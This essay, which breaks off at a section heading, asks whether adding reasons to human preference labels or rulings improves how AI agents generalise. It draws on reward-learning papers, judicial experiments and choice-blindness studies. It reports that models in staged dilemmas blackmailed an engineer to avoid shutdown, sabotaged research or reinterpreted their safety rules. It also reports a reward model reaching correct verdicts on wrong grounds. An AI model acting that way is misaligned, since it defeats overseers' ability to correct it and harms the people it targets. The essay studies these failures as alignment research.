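Researchers who train AI models can test whether reasons help, whereas nobody could rerun the Supreme Court's disputes with full opinions. They can train one model on preference labels and another on the same labels with reasons attached, then see which does better on new cases. Several teams published related experiments in 2026. Their reasons came from a simulator's reward function, paid annotators or other language models, and how well each result applies to human rulings depends on the source of the reasons.

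### Turning a reason into a direction

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, the paper with the red and blue boxes, presents a method called ReCouPLe. A neural network called the encoder turns each recorded robot movement into a list of numbers, φ. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into a list of the same length, θ, and the reason into a third list, ψ. ReCouPLe scores a movement by multiplying the matching entries of φ and θ and adding up the products, which is written φ·θ.

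A list of numbers also describes a direction in space, so "the cube is larger" becomes a direction. ReCouPLe splits φ into the part that lies along the reason's direction and the remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\psi\cdot\psi}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The score splits in the same way, into a reason part φ∥·θ and a remainder φ⊥·θ.

Suppose the lists have only two numbers, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). An encoder that has learned to encode colour might turn the movement with the large red cube into (1, 3) and the one with the small blue cube into (1, 1). Their scores are 2.6 and 1.4, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.77. Training on labels alone would change this encoder only a little, because it already predicts the label fairly well.

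ReCouPLe's first penalty applies the formula to the reason parts alone. Both are 0.8 here, so the probability drops to 0.5 and the penalty rises from 0.26 to 0.69. Training can reduce it only by making the movements differ along the reason's direction. If the encoder learns to represent the movements as (3, 1) and (1, 1), the reason parts become 2.4 and 0.8, and the penalty falls to 0.18.

The second penalty has two versions. The strict version is the squared difference between the remainders, which is 1.44 for the first encoder and zero for the second. The looser version only pushes the reason parts to differ by more than the remainders do. A third penalty applies when the reason part makes up more than a set share of the score, which stops the encoder from putting everything into the reason's direction.

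After training, the model scores a movement using only the movement and the task description, so nobody has to supply reasons for new cases. The reasons are what Vapnik and Vashist call privileged information, which is available only during training.

### The colour swap

The researchers built four simulated tasks, in which a robot arm picks, pushes, places or pulls the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for pushing and placing. Each task had 1,000 pairs of movements, and the reason given for every pair was that the cube is larger. For the test, the researchers swapped the colours. The table gives the accuracy on the picking task after the swap. Guessing would score 0.5.

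| Training data | Two tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.600 | 0.707 |
| Labels and reasons, naive method | 0.620 | 0.700 |
| Labels and reasons, ReCouPLe (strict) | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| Labels and reasons, ReCouPLe (looser) | 0.633 | 0.600 |

A model trained on labels for the picking task alone scored 0.980 with the familiar colours and 0.540 after the swap. The ReCouPLe model scored 0.820 after the swap, but it had also trained on a second task in which the colours were reversed. A model trained on labels for both tasks scored 0.600, so the reasons themselves accounted for 22 of the 28 points between the first two models. With four tasks, reasons added fewer than seven points. This is to be expected, because varied cases can supply some of the same information as a reason.

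The strict version still scored 0.783 when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, and 0.767 when half did. More reasons should not make the model worse, so differences of a point or two in these three-run averages are probably noise. Replacing the single reason with sixteen paraphrases of it raised the score to 0.867.

The naive method adds a penalty that trains the encoder to place preferred movements further along the reason's direction, but leaves the main score unchanged. The model can therefore encode size and still score by colour. The method gained two points with two tasks and nothing with four. It did much better when the models received camera images instead of a list of the cubes' properties. With images and four tasks, labels alone scored 0.533 on picking, the naive method 0.807 and ReCouPLe 0.960.

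Most of ReCouPLe's gain came from the second penalty, which discourages the model from using anything other than the stated reason. Averaged over the two tasks, accuracy after the swap was 0.872 with this penalty, 0.726 without it, and 0.710 with labels alone. The penalty assumes that nothing but the stated reason matters. That was true for the cubes, but people who give a reason usually don't mean that. When the panel writes "They expose a living third party", it doesn't claim that the father's mark counted for nothing, but an agent trained with this penalty would learn to ignore the mark.

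The looser version is meant for cases with several reasons. In one test, the reasons varied from pair to pair and the confound was the background colour. After the backgrounds were swapped, models trained on labels alone scored 0.367 and 0.227 on two pushing tasks, compared with 0.713 and 0.760 for the strict version and 0.793 and 0.900 for the looser one.

### Reasons and a new task

ReCouPLe also helped a model with a task it had never trained on. The researchers trained models on pushing a puck to a goal, pushing it around a wall, and lifting it over a wall, then tested them on lifting the puck to a goal with no wall. Models trained on labels alone scored 0.547, hardly better than guessing. Those trained with the naive use of reasons scored 0.553, and those trained with ReCouPLe scored 0.663. The test had only 100 pairs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

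In all these experiments the reasons were accurate by construction. For the cubes, a program chose the movement with the larger cube and attached the matching reason. For the puck, the simulator's true reward was a sum of components such as keeping a firm grip or getting closer to the goal. The program calculated how far each component favoured the preferred movement and drew one at random as the reason, giving components with larger advantages a higher chance. If three components favoured the movement by 2, 1 and 0, their chances were 67%, 24% and 9%. The program sometimes cited a minor component, but never anything outside the reward.

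The results show that a model can use a correct reason to avoid relying on a confound, if the training method is designed for it. The researchers have not tested the method with human annotators, and they acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly. They also did not measure what happens when some of the reasons are wrong.

### Reasons written to fit a label

Some collections of preference labels include human reasons. In HelpSteer3, a public data set, annotators wrote feedback on about 40,500 pairs of replies, explaining how the two compared. Such feedback is expensive to collect, and far more labels exist without it, so several teams have had language models write reasons for labels that people gave earlier.

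Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, first trained a language model on HelpSteer3 to act as a writer. It received a question, two replies and the human label, and learned to produce a justification. It then wrote several justifications for each of a million labels that had none. The researchers kept the justification *z* with the highest value of

$$-\frac{\log p(z \mid \text{case, label})}{\log p(z)}$$

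This score favours justifications that fit the particular case. A stock phrase that suits any pair of replies might have a log-probability of −30 given the case and −40 without the case, which gives −0.75. A specific justification might have −40 and −100, which gives −0.4, so it scores higher even though it is less probable.

A reward model then learned to write a reason before its verdict. In three further rounds, the reward model labelled half a million new comparisons, the writer justified those labels, and the reward model trained on the results. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned it on HelpSteer3 itself. It scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better reply when the difference is subtle or the style misleading. A model trained on the same human labels to write its verdict directly scored 79.2%, and one that gave a numerical score reached 76.0%.

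That gain could have several sources. GRAM-R² trained on 1.5 million comparisons that the other two models never saw, and it can work through a case in writing before it decides. The amount of data clearly mattered, since accuracy rose most as the researchers added 1.5 million examples with machine-written reasons to HelpSteer3 and its human reasons.

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with a stricter check to train a model to judge generated images. A large "teacher" model was given two images, the request and the human preference, and justified the preference on grounds such as faithfulness to the request and visual quality. The researchers then gave the teacher its own justification without the human preference and asked which image people had preferred. They kept the justification only if the teacher answered correctly, which it did about 72% of the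 time. A smaller model then learned to produce the justifications and verdicts without seeing the human preference.

On one image-editing test, the small model scored 50.1% before training and 80.1% afterwards, above the teacher's 76.3%. A version that learned from the teacher without this procedure scored 62.8%. The researchers credit the structured reasons. But the small model also learned the human preferences through this procedure, so the gap may come from the labels as much as from the reasons. Their comparison doesn't include the same small model trained on the same labels without reasons, which would separate the two effects. It does include EditReward, which was trained on many more labels and scored 65.7%, but EditReward has a different base model.

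Neither method recovers why a person chose one option. If an annotator clicked on the longer reply because she was tired, the writer would still produce a plausible reason for her choice, perhaps that the reply was more accurate. The reward model would then learn a reason that played no part in her choice. That may sometimes improve on her judgment, but the reason is another judgment by the writer, not evidence about hers.

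### Right verdicts on the wrong grounds

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, tried to avoid such after-the-fact justification by hiding the label from the teacher. The teacher first lists the differences between two replies, quotes the passages that show them, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the question asked for them. The teacher then writes criteria with access only to that list, so that it cannot tailor them to a reply it already prefers. Finally, it applies the criteria and picks a winner. The researchers discarded every example in which the winner disagreed with the human label or a quotation did not appear in the reply.

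A smaller model learned from these examples and then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. The second measures how well the model's grounds match the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gave four grounds, and the model gave three, two of which match with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The second number is then 1.7 divided by 4, or 0.425, so the reward is 0.425 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The model cannot raise its score by listing dozens of grounds, because the number that count is capped at the number the teacher gave, and each can match only one of the teacher's.

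The researchers tested this on HelpSteer3 comparisons where the human annotators had agreed. They measured how often the model's verdict was correct, how many of the reference grounds it found, and how often it reached a correct verdict without them.

| Training | Correct verdicts | Reference grounds found | Correct on the wrong grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
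| Then rewarded for verdicts only | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then rewarded for verdicts and grounds | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding verdicts alone raised accuracy by less than a point, while the rate of correct verdicts on the wrong grounds doubled. The accuracy figure hid this damage, but it showed on a harder test, RM-Bench, where the model rewarded for verdicts alone fell from 73.5% to 71.8% and the model rewarded for both verdicts and reasons rose to 76.1%. Accuracy on familiar comparisons also hid a problem in Tien and colleagues' robots, whose reward relied on the wrong features.

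However, another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, produced the reference grounds in the required format, rather than the annotators themselves. The table therefore measures agreement with one model's account of why people preferred a reply. It is good evidence that training on outcomes can detach a model's verdicts from its grounds, but weaker evidence that the full method recovers human reasons.

### Teaching conduct with explanations

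A reward model only judges replies, but developers also train language models directly on examples of good behaviour, which can include explanations or leave them out. Anthropic compared examples with and without explanations in training its model Claude, after finding that models from across the industry sometimes behaved badly in staged dilemmas. In one, a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

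In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that misbehaved in 22% of runs across three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always declined the unethical option, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Choosing the transcripts by the scores of the company's own reward model worked even worse.

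They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant again declined in these transcripts, but it more often discussed its values and the ethics of the situation. Training on the best version cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data cut it to about 1%.

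In the next data set, which was less like the test, the user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, and the assistant gave advice in an ordinary conversation. Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the staged dilemmas. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score on a broader assessment of misconduct. It extended what it learned from advising a person to acting alone with access to a company's email. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on the staged dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

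Kutasov and colleagues summarise the experiments with the phrase "the reasons matter more than the actions". The test of the advice data complicates this claim. To produce the data, Claude first answered each user under an instruction to follow its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. A model trained on the first answers misbehaved in 19% of runs, against about 1% for a model trained on the rewritten ones.

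Training on the original answers achieved almost nothing, even though they were also advice, which normally includes some explanation. So merely including explanations did not help. The rewrite could have improved the reasoning, the recommended action, or the overall tone and care, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

The 15% and 3% results come closer to isolating the effect of reasons, because the assistant declined in both sets of transcripts. But the added instruction changed more than the explanation. In a published example, the assistant also plans to document the situation openly and raise the unfair rule through proper channels, so its conduct is better and it also gives more reasoning. A cleaner test would keep every action and recommendation the same, then delete the explanations from one copy of the data and replace them with irrelevant ones in another.

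Claude wrote both the behavior and the explanations, under instructions and principles that people had written, so the reasons are not those of human judges either. Claude addressed the explanations to the user, with its separate reasoning mode switched off. The experiment is closer to a court that trains its clerks on opinions written as examples than to a panel that explains its own past decisions.

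### The same examples, two different lessons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) supplied the reasons before the examples. They first trained a model on a large body of generated text discussing its model spec, a document that describes how the developer wants the model to behave, and then trained it on examples of the behaviour.

Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The researchers gave one copy of a small model documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and gave another copy documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and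 fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models given the documents but not trained on the cheese data showed these values less.

The panel's bare refusal is ambiguous in the same way, because it fits both the father's mark and the exposed third party. The cheese experiment shows that an explanation, even a false one, can settle how a model extends such a verdict. Both copies adopted the explanation they were given, and the data could not correct either of them. A panel that misstated its reason would steer the agent just as effectively.

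The researchers then turned to the staged dilemmas, using a spec that explained, among other things, why fear of being replaced can distort judgment. One model's rate of misconduct fell from 68% to 5% and another's from 54% to 7%. Training on examples that included written reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. With many more examples, the second model's rate fell almost to zero with or without the documents, so in that case the documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed. In Anthropic's experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories narrated the characters' reasons, but Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

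Li and colleagues also compared rules with and without reasons, using three specs with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each one, and the third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. The training data was the same size for all three. Both additions reduced misconduct, so part of the benefit of reasons may come from saying more about what a rule requires.

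Explanations did better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify something harmful. In one model this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In the other the figures were 6%, 2% and zero. This is a version of the narrow, opportunistic reading of precedent that Mullins worried about in courts, where his account relied on professional pressure to restrain judges. Explanations seem to have had some of the same effect on these models without that pressure, although the tests covered only one kind of dilemma.

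The experiment, however, used five general rules with explanations, which are closer to a statute with a preamble than to a set of decided cases. It doesn't show whether a reason attached to a single decision would work the same way.

### Past decisions in the prompt

A model can also use rulings without being trained on them, if they are in its prompt. In the language-model version of Chen and Zhang's case law grounding, a search found the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one. GPT-4 then compared the new case with each of these separately, using the past comment and the moderator's decision, and answered only whether the past case was relevant. The most common outcome among the relevant cases became the decision.

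The precedents carried no reasons, yet the method beat written guidelines in four of the five groups. The fifth was a Reddit community that judges people's behaviour in personal disputes. There, binding precedents gave no significant gain for people or for the model, but people who read the same past cases and then decided freely were 20 points more accurate than people with the guidelines. Chen and Zhang suggest that the community's lenient and rather vague standards may explain the difference. People who decide freely can weigh past cases rather than just count their outcomes, and reasons might also help them do this.

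Some of the human results rest on little data. Paid participants judged comments in batches of ten, and the study had one batch for the coronavirus community, two for the games community and three for the disputes community. The gain of 23.3 points for the coronavirus community therefore comes from ten comments. For moderation, the study treated the moderators' original decisions as correct, though they might decide differently on careful reflection.

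### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trains two systems on the same human judges' rulings, one with the judges' own reasons and one without, and then tests both on new cases that those judges decide. ReCouPLe makes this comparison, but with simulated judges. HelpSteer3 contains human verdicts with human reasons, but GRAM-R² mixed them with machine-written ones. Chen and Zhang tested their system against human decisions, but without reasons.

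In the letters case, the panel would rule on a few hundred requests and write its reasons at the time. One copy of the agent would receive the verdicts, and a second the verdicts with the reasons. A third would receive the verdicts with reasons taken from other cases, to test whether extra text about the subject helps by itself. All three would then handle new requests that separate facts that usually occur together, for example with letters that expose someone but that the father never marked private. The panel would decide these requests carefully before seeing any agent's decisions.

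The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose the first two agents disagree on 15 of every 100 new requests, and the one with reasons is right about ten of those 15. The panel would have to rule on about 470 new requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold.

The experiment should also account for the time it takes to give reasons. If a ruling with a written reason takes ten times as long as a click, then 200 reasoned rulings take as long as 2,000 bare verdicts. The ReCouPLe experiments tested both amounts. After the colour swap, 200 pairs with reasons scored 0.733 on picking and 0.747 on placing, while 2,000 pairs with labels only scored 0.693 and 0.767. If the two sets did take equal time, they were about equally good, even though the simulator's reasons were always right.

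## Whether the stated reason is what decided the case

The reasons in the ReCouPLe experiments were always true, but the reasons people give may not be. Suppose Ana, one of the panelists in the letters case, votes to refuse and writes "They expose a living third party", but the rude note the daughter sent with her request tipped her decision. Ana may not know that the note moved her. She may know it and keep quiet, because a ruling isn't supposed to depend on manners. Or the exposure may have mattered most and the note a little, and Ana wrote down only the main reason because the form had one line.

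These are different problems for an agent. If Ana simplified, her reason is true but incomplete, and the agent goes wrong only where the ground she left out would have changed the decision. If she kept her real reason quiet, she could still give it in a confidential questionnaire. If she doesn't know her real reason, questioning her won't help. Someone would have to give many panelists the same request, half with a rude note and half with a polite one, and compare their decisions. Two law professors ran this kind of experiment on judges.

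### One point of law, two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge had a little under an hour to read the documents, decide, and write a short explanation. The defendant had been the top general of a country bordering Bosnia. He had kept an armed group in Bosnia supplied with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing that it was shelling and massacring civilians. Both sides agreed that he had not aimed his help at the crimes. The appeal therefore depended on whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at a crime, in which case he would go free.

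The researchers varied two things at random. One was the earlier decision each judge received, either *Vasiljević*, which used that phrase in describing the offence, or *Šainović*, which rejected it. Neither decision settled the appeal, because *Vasiljević* had described the offence only in passing and *Šainović* concerned an officer who served in the same army as the killers.

The other variation was the defendant himself, and the study's *Online Appendix* reproduces both versions. Seventeen judges got Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Fifteen got Borislav Vuković, a Serb who had told the trial court that his "only regret about the war is that too few of Serbia's enemies died". The law treats such things as irrelevant to guilt, though a court may weigh them when it sets the sentence. The entries in the appendix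 add up to these numbers of convictions upheld:

| Precedent the judge received | Horvat | Vuković | Both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vasiljević* (favours acquittal) | 3 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 |
| *Šainović* (favours conviction) | 4 of 11 | 7 of 7 | 11 of 18 |
| Both precedents | 7 of 17 | 13 of 15 | 20 of 32 |

Judges upheld the conviction 87% of the time for Vuković and 41% of the time for Horvat. The precedent had no detectable effect, and the small difference observed was in the wrong direction. Law professors surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

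The judges' explanations did not reveal this. Of the 29 who gave any, 20 discussed the precedent. Others wrote about the wording of the statute, the general's knowledge, or the risk of turning every supplier of arms into a war criminal. Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' reasons left out the defendant's characteristics. The closest to an exception was a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction and dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

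Ten judges followed the precedent and ten set it aside. In Vuković's case, all five judges who discussed the unfavourable *Šainović* followed it, while five of the six who discussed the favourable *Vasiljević* avoided applying it. One judge dismissed *Vasiljević* as dicta, and another admitted that the passage in *Šainović* was dicta too but wanted to make it law. In Horvat's case, three of the six who discussed *Šainović* set it aside. Each of these moves is respectable legal reasoning, and no judge contradicted himself, because different judges made them. The numbers are also tiny. But the pattern is what one would expect if dislike of the defendant had helped the judges choose among arguments that were all available anyway.

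### How much weight the experiment can bear

With 32 judges, the 45-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 16 to 75 points. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong verdict, since their written reasons support the opposite one. Counting them by their reasons gives 14 of 15 against 9 of 17, which shrinks the gap to 40 points. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables like this, then gives a *p*-value of about 0.018. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The finding that precedent had no effect is even less certain, because an experiment this small could easily miss a true effect of 30 points.

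The two versions differed in more than how sympathetic the defendant was. In Vuković's case, the prosecution's brief had an extra closing paragraph asking for a strong statement that generals at headquarters can be as guilty as soldiers in the field. In Horvat's case, the defence had the extra paragraph. Part of the gap may therefore come from the extra paragraph, or from the defendants' nationalities, rather than from how likeable they were.

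In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann, Klöhn and six co-authors then gave the same appeal to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, including the American judges from the first experiment. Their working paper, *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020), has the details. Outside the United States, the researchers added a much stronger precedent, a disguised version of the tribunal's actual decision on the same facts, which favoured acquittal.

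Judges upheld Vuković's conviction nine percentage points more often than Horvat's (*p* = 0.06). The American judges account for much of that gap, and by a rough calculation it was only five or six points among the others. Compared with the precedent for conviction, the strong precedent for acquittal lowered the rate at which judges upheld convictions by six points and the weak one by five, neither of them a statistically significant difference. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the six-point difference grew to eleven, which is still small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). A judge's citation of the precedent was therefore only weak evidence that it had influenced the decision.

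The researchers put their claim carefully. They don't say that precedent never matters, and they point out that every American court has followed the 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. Their claim concerns cases that no earlier decision squarely answers, where they could rule out a precedent effect much larger than the effect of the defendant. (Even that leaves some room, since the upper end of their estimate puts the precedent's effect on the odds at 2.6 times the defendant's.)

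Not every experiment found the sympathy effect. In the preregistered experiment reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions and no evidence that sympathy did. An agent's designer should probably conclude from the three experiments together that judges' opinions overstate how far a debatable precedent decides the case, and that sympathy sometimes accounts for part of the difference, though nobody has established how much.

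The gap between the groups also doesn't show that any particular judge was swayed by the defendant, because each judge saw only one. Taken at face value, a 45-point gap means that at least 45 in 100 judges would have reached a different verdict with the other defendant, but up to 55 may have decided for exactly the reasons they wrote. Even a judge who was swayed may have reported honestly. If loathing for Vuković made the argument about dicta look convincing, the judge did rely on that argument, and the opinion left out why it seemed convincing.

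### What people can report about their own choices

The judges had a motive to conceal their reasons, since no judge wants to write that the defendant was hateful. The 2020 paper argues that judges generally have to project a certain image in their opinions to keep their legitimacy. So the experiment cannot show whether the judges concealed their reasons or were unaware of them. Psychologists have found that people misreported their reasons even for choices where they had nothing to hide.

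The classic paper is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one demonstration, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they drew 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked why they did something often give a plausible theory of why anyone would do it, without looking inward at all. As evidence, they cited experiments in which people who had only heard the situation described named the same influences as those who had been in it.

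In fairness to the shoppers, each saw only one arrangement. The influence of position shows up only when many shoppers are compared, so none of them could have observed it. "This one felt softer" may be an honest and accurate account of what the choice was like, but it is little help in predicting the next choice. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that people report correctly when the real influence is obvious and plausible. A panelist who refuses because the letters name a woman in hiding probably knows that this is the reason.

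In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided the objection by secretly switching what people had chosen. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately about 13% of the time, or about a quarter of the time on a generous count that included later suspicions. Otherwise they explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers found these explanations about as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices. They named the effect choice blindness.

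*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, tested moral judgments, which are closer to rulings than snap judgments of faces are. In the study, 160 people rated their agreement with twelve moral statements on a clipboard survey, some of them general principles and others about issues in the news. A trick page then reversed the wording of two statements, so that a person who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the participants went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first marked. People who can do this can also write a fluent opinion for a verdict they reached on other grounds.

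How often stated reasons decide verdicts is disputed, and the debate over "moral dumbfounding" shows why. Around 2000, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told some thirty students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students condemned it. An interviewer then rebutted their reasons one by one, reminding them, for example, that there would be no child to suffer birth defects. Many gave up their reasons but still condemned it, saying they couldn't explain why and just knew it was wrong. Haidt took this as evidence that moral verdicts come from quick intuitions, and that people mostly look for reasons afterwards.

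Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman re-examined the story in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). Many of their participants did not believe the story's stipulation that the siblings would come to no harm. Others held that incest is wrong regardless of its consequences. Royzman and colleagues count both as reasons, and after setting aside the participants who held either one, they found hardly anyone who had a firm verdict and no reason for it. On this view, the interviewer wrongly reported that the students had no reasons, because he had dismissed the ones they gave.

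Cillian McHugh and colleagues answered in 2020 that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that the verdict rests on it. They required people to give the reason unprompted and to apply it in other situations. Few participants did both when the reason was harm, and dumbfounding reappeared. The second requirement is more useful for training an agent, because a reason that a person doesn't apply to the next case will mislead an agent that does.

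### The same appeal before a language model

We might expect a system that learns mostly from judges' writing to decide cases the way judges say they do in their opinions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the same two variations. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not.

This is the reverse of what the American judges did and much like what students did. Spamann and Klöhn (2023), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had run the experiment on 91 students at elite American law schools and compared them with 31 of the judges. The students' decisions followed the precedent rather than sympathy. The students also differed from the judges in how they consulted the documents and in the kinds of reasons they wrote.

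Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. In their summary of the paper, which another model, Claude, drafted and they lightly edited, they report that GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary attributes this to the model's architecture. That goes well beyond the evidence, since a few prompts failed to shift one model and nobody tried training it on the judges' verdicts.

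Posner described a follow-up in a public lecture in April 2026, which the University of Chicago Law School reported in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. His explanation is that such models learn the "official story" of law, the reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to what influenced the judges who wrote it. He similarly doubts the models' own explanations, because it isn't clear that the reasons they give produced their decisions.

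The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, GPT-4o is an accidental example of a system trained on reasoned opinions. But GPT-4o also learned from much else, and its developers trained it to be helpful and fair. That training alone might make it ignore a defendant's nationality. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, as in the missing comparison described in the last section.

A learner given the 32 bare verdicts, along with the defendant and the precedent in each case, would learn to be hard on Vuković. The rule "uphold if the defendant is Vuković" matches 23 of the decisions, while always upholding matches 20. The rule "uphold if the precedent favours conviction" matches 16, no better than tossing a coin. The learner would learn to be hard on Vuković more firmly from a larger sample with the same pattern.

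### Causes or avowed reasons

Of these two systems, the one that copies the verdicts predicts the judges better, but it may not extend their rulings more faithfully, because that depends on what the judges would endorse on careful reflection. Suppose someone showed a judge who had upheld Vuković's conviction that she would have freed Horvat on the same evidence. She would probably be embarrassed and try to correct one decision or the other, since she wouldn't think the law of aiding and abetting is stricter for unpleasant people. If so, the agent should follow the reason she gave, even though it isn't what decided her case.

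A stated reason is useful even if it isn't what decided the case. A judge writing an opinion chooses, from the considerations that might support the verdict, the ones she is prepared to defend to other people. She leaves out sympathy because she would not defend it. An agent that wants to know what she would endorse can therefore learn from the omission as well as from the reason, whether she concealed the sympathy or never noticed it. This assumes that she would disown the sympathy, and nobody went back to ask the judges whether they would.

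Posner and Saran would expect some judges to refuse. They argue that if experienced judges are better at their job than law students, their departures from the rules may be part of what makes them better. Posner asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" A *Washington Post* column that the law school excerpted interpreted the result as a sign of either fallible judges or wise ones, and suggested that the two might be the same.

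That is a weak defence of this particular departure. Horvat and Vuković had done the same things with the same knowledge, and the question on appeal was what an offence consists of. If remorse ought to count, it can count at sentencing. The inference from seniority is also weak, because judges could be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring a hateful speech.

In general, though, the worry is sound, because people's feelings can be wiser than the principles they profess. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett illustrated this in 1974 with Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck accepts his town's morality, which treats Jim as property and helping him as theft. He tries to do his duty and turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes that he is a bad boy. An agent that had learned from Huck's stated reasons would have sent Jim back, while one that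 had learned from his conduct would have let him go. Careful reflection might not have corrected the first agent, because Huck did reflect and reached the wrong conclusion.

So the choice between opinions and verdicts depends on what the unstated cause is. It may be a bias that the judge would be ashamed of, or a sound perception that she can't put into words or is afraid to publish. Some of the students who condemned Julie and Mark may have been responding to a real risk of harm, even though the story said there was none. In the judges' experiment, the unstated cause looks much more like bias. For most panels, nobody will know in advance which kind of cause is at work.

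Following the stated reasons also doesn't remove the influence of the judges' sympathy. If Vuković's appeal comes first, the court probably upholds his conviction and announces that aiding and abetting doesn't require specific direction. The agent applies that rule to everyone, and Horvat goes to prison too. If Horvat's appeal comes first, the court is more likely to announce that specific direction is required, and Vuković goes free. Either way the agent, unlike the judges, treats the two men alike. But the rule it applies depends on the order of the appeals, because of a sympathy that neither opinion mentions.

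An agent that has both the opinions and the verdicts can look for patterns in the verdicts that no opinion explains. Suppose it finds that the panel refuses people who send rude notes twice as often as people who send polite ones. Ana may be mortified when she sees the figures and ask to rehear the cases. Or she may say that, in her experience, the rude notes come from relatives the dead man had fallen out with, and that estrangement is a reason to refuse. In that case, the panel can give estrangement as a reason in its next opinion, and the agent can ask about it directly instead of relying on the tone of the notes.

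## Whether having to give reasons changes the verdict

A panel that has to write down its reasons may reach a different outcome from one that only has to click "refuse". American judges have long suspected this of themselves. They say that an opinion "won't write" when a judge tries to justify an intended result on paper and finds that the argument fails. Patricia Wald, an appeals judge, wrote in 1995 that it was not so unusual to switch the result midway. If she was right, a developer who asks annotators for reasons also changes the labels, and an agent trained on those labels will behave differently even if it never sees the reasons.

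### Verdict first or reasons first

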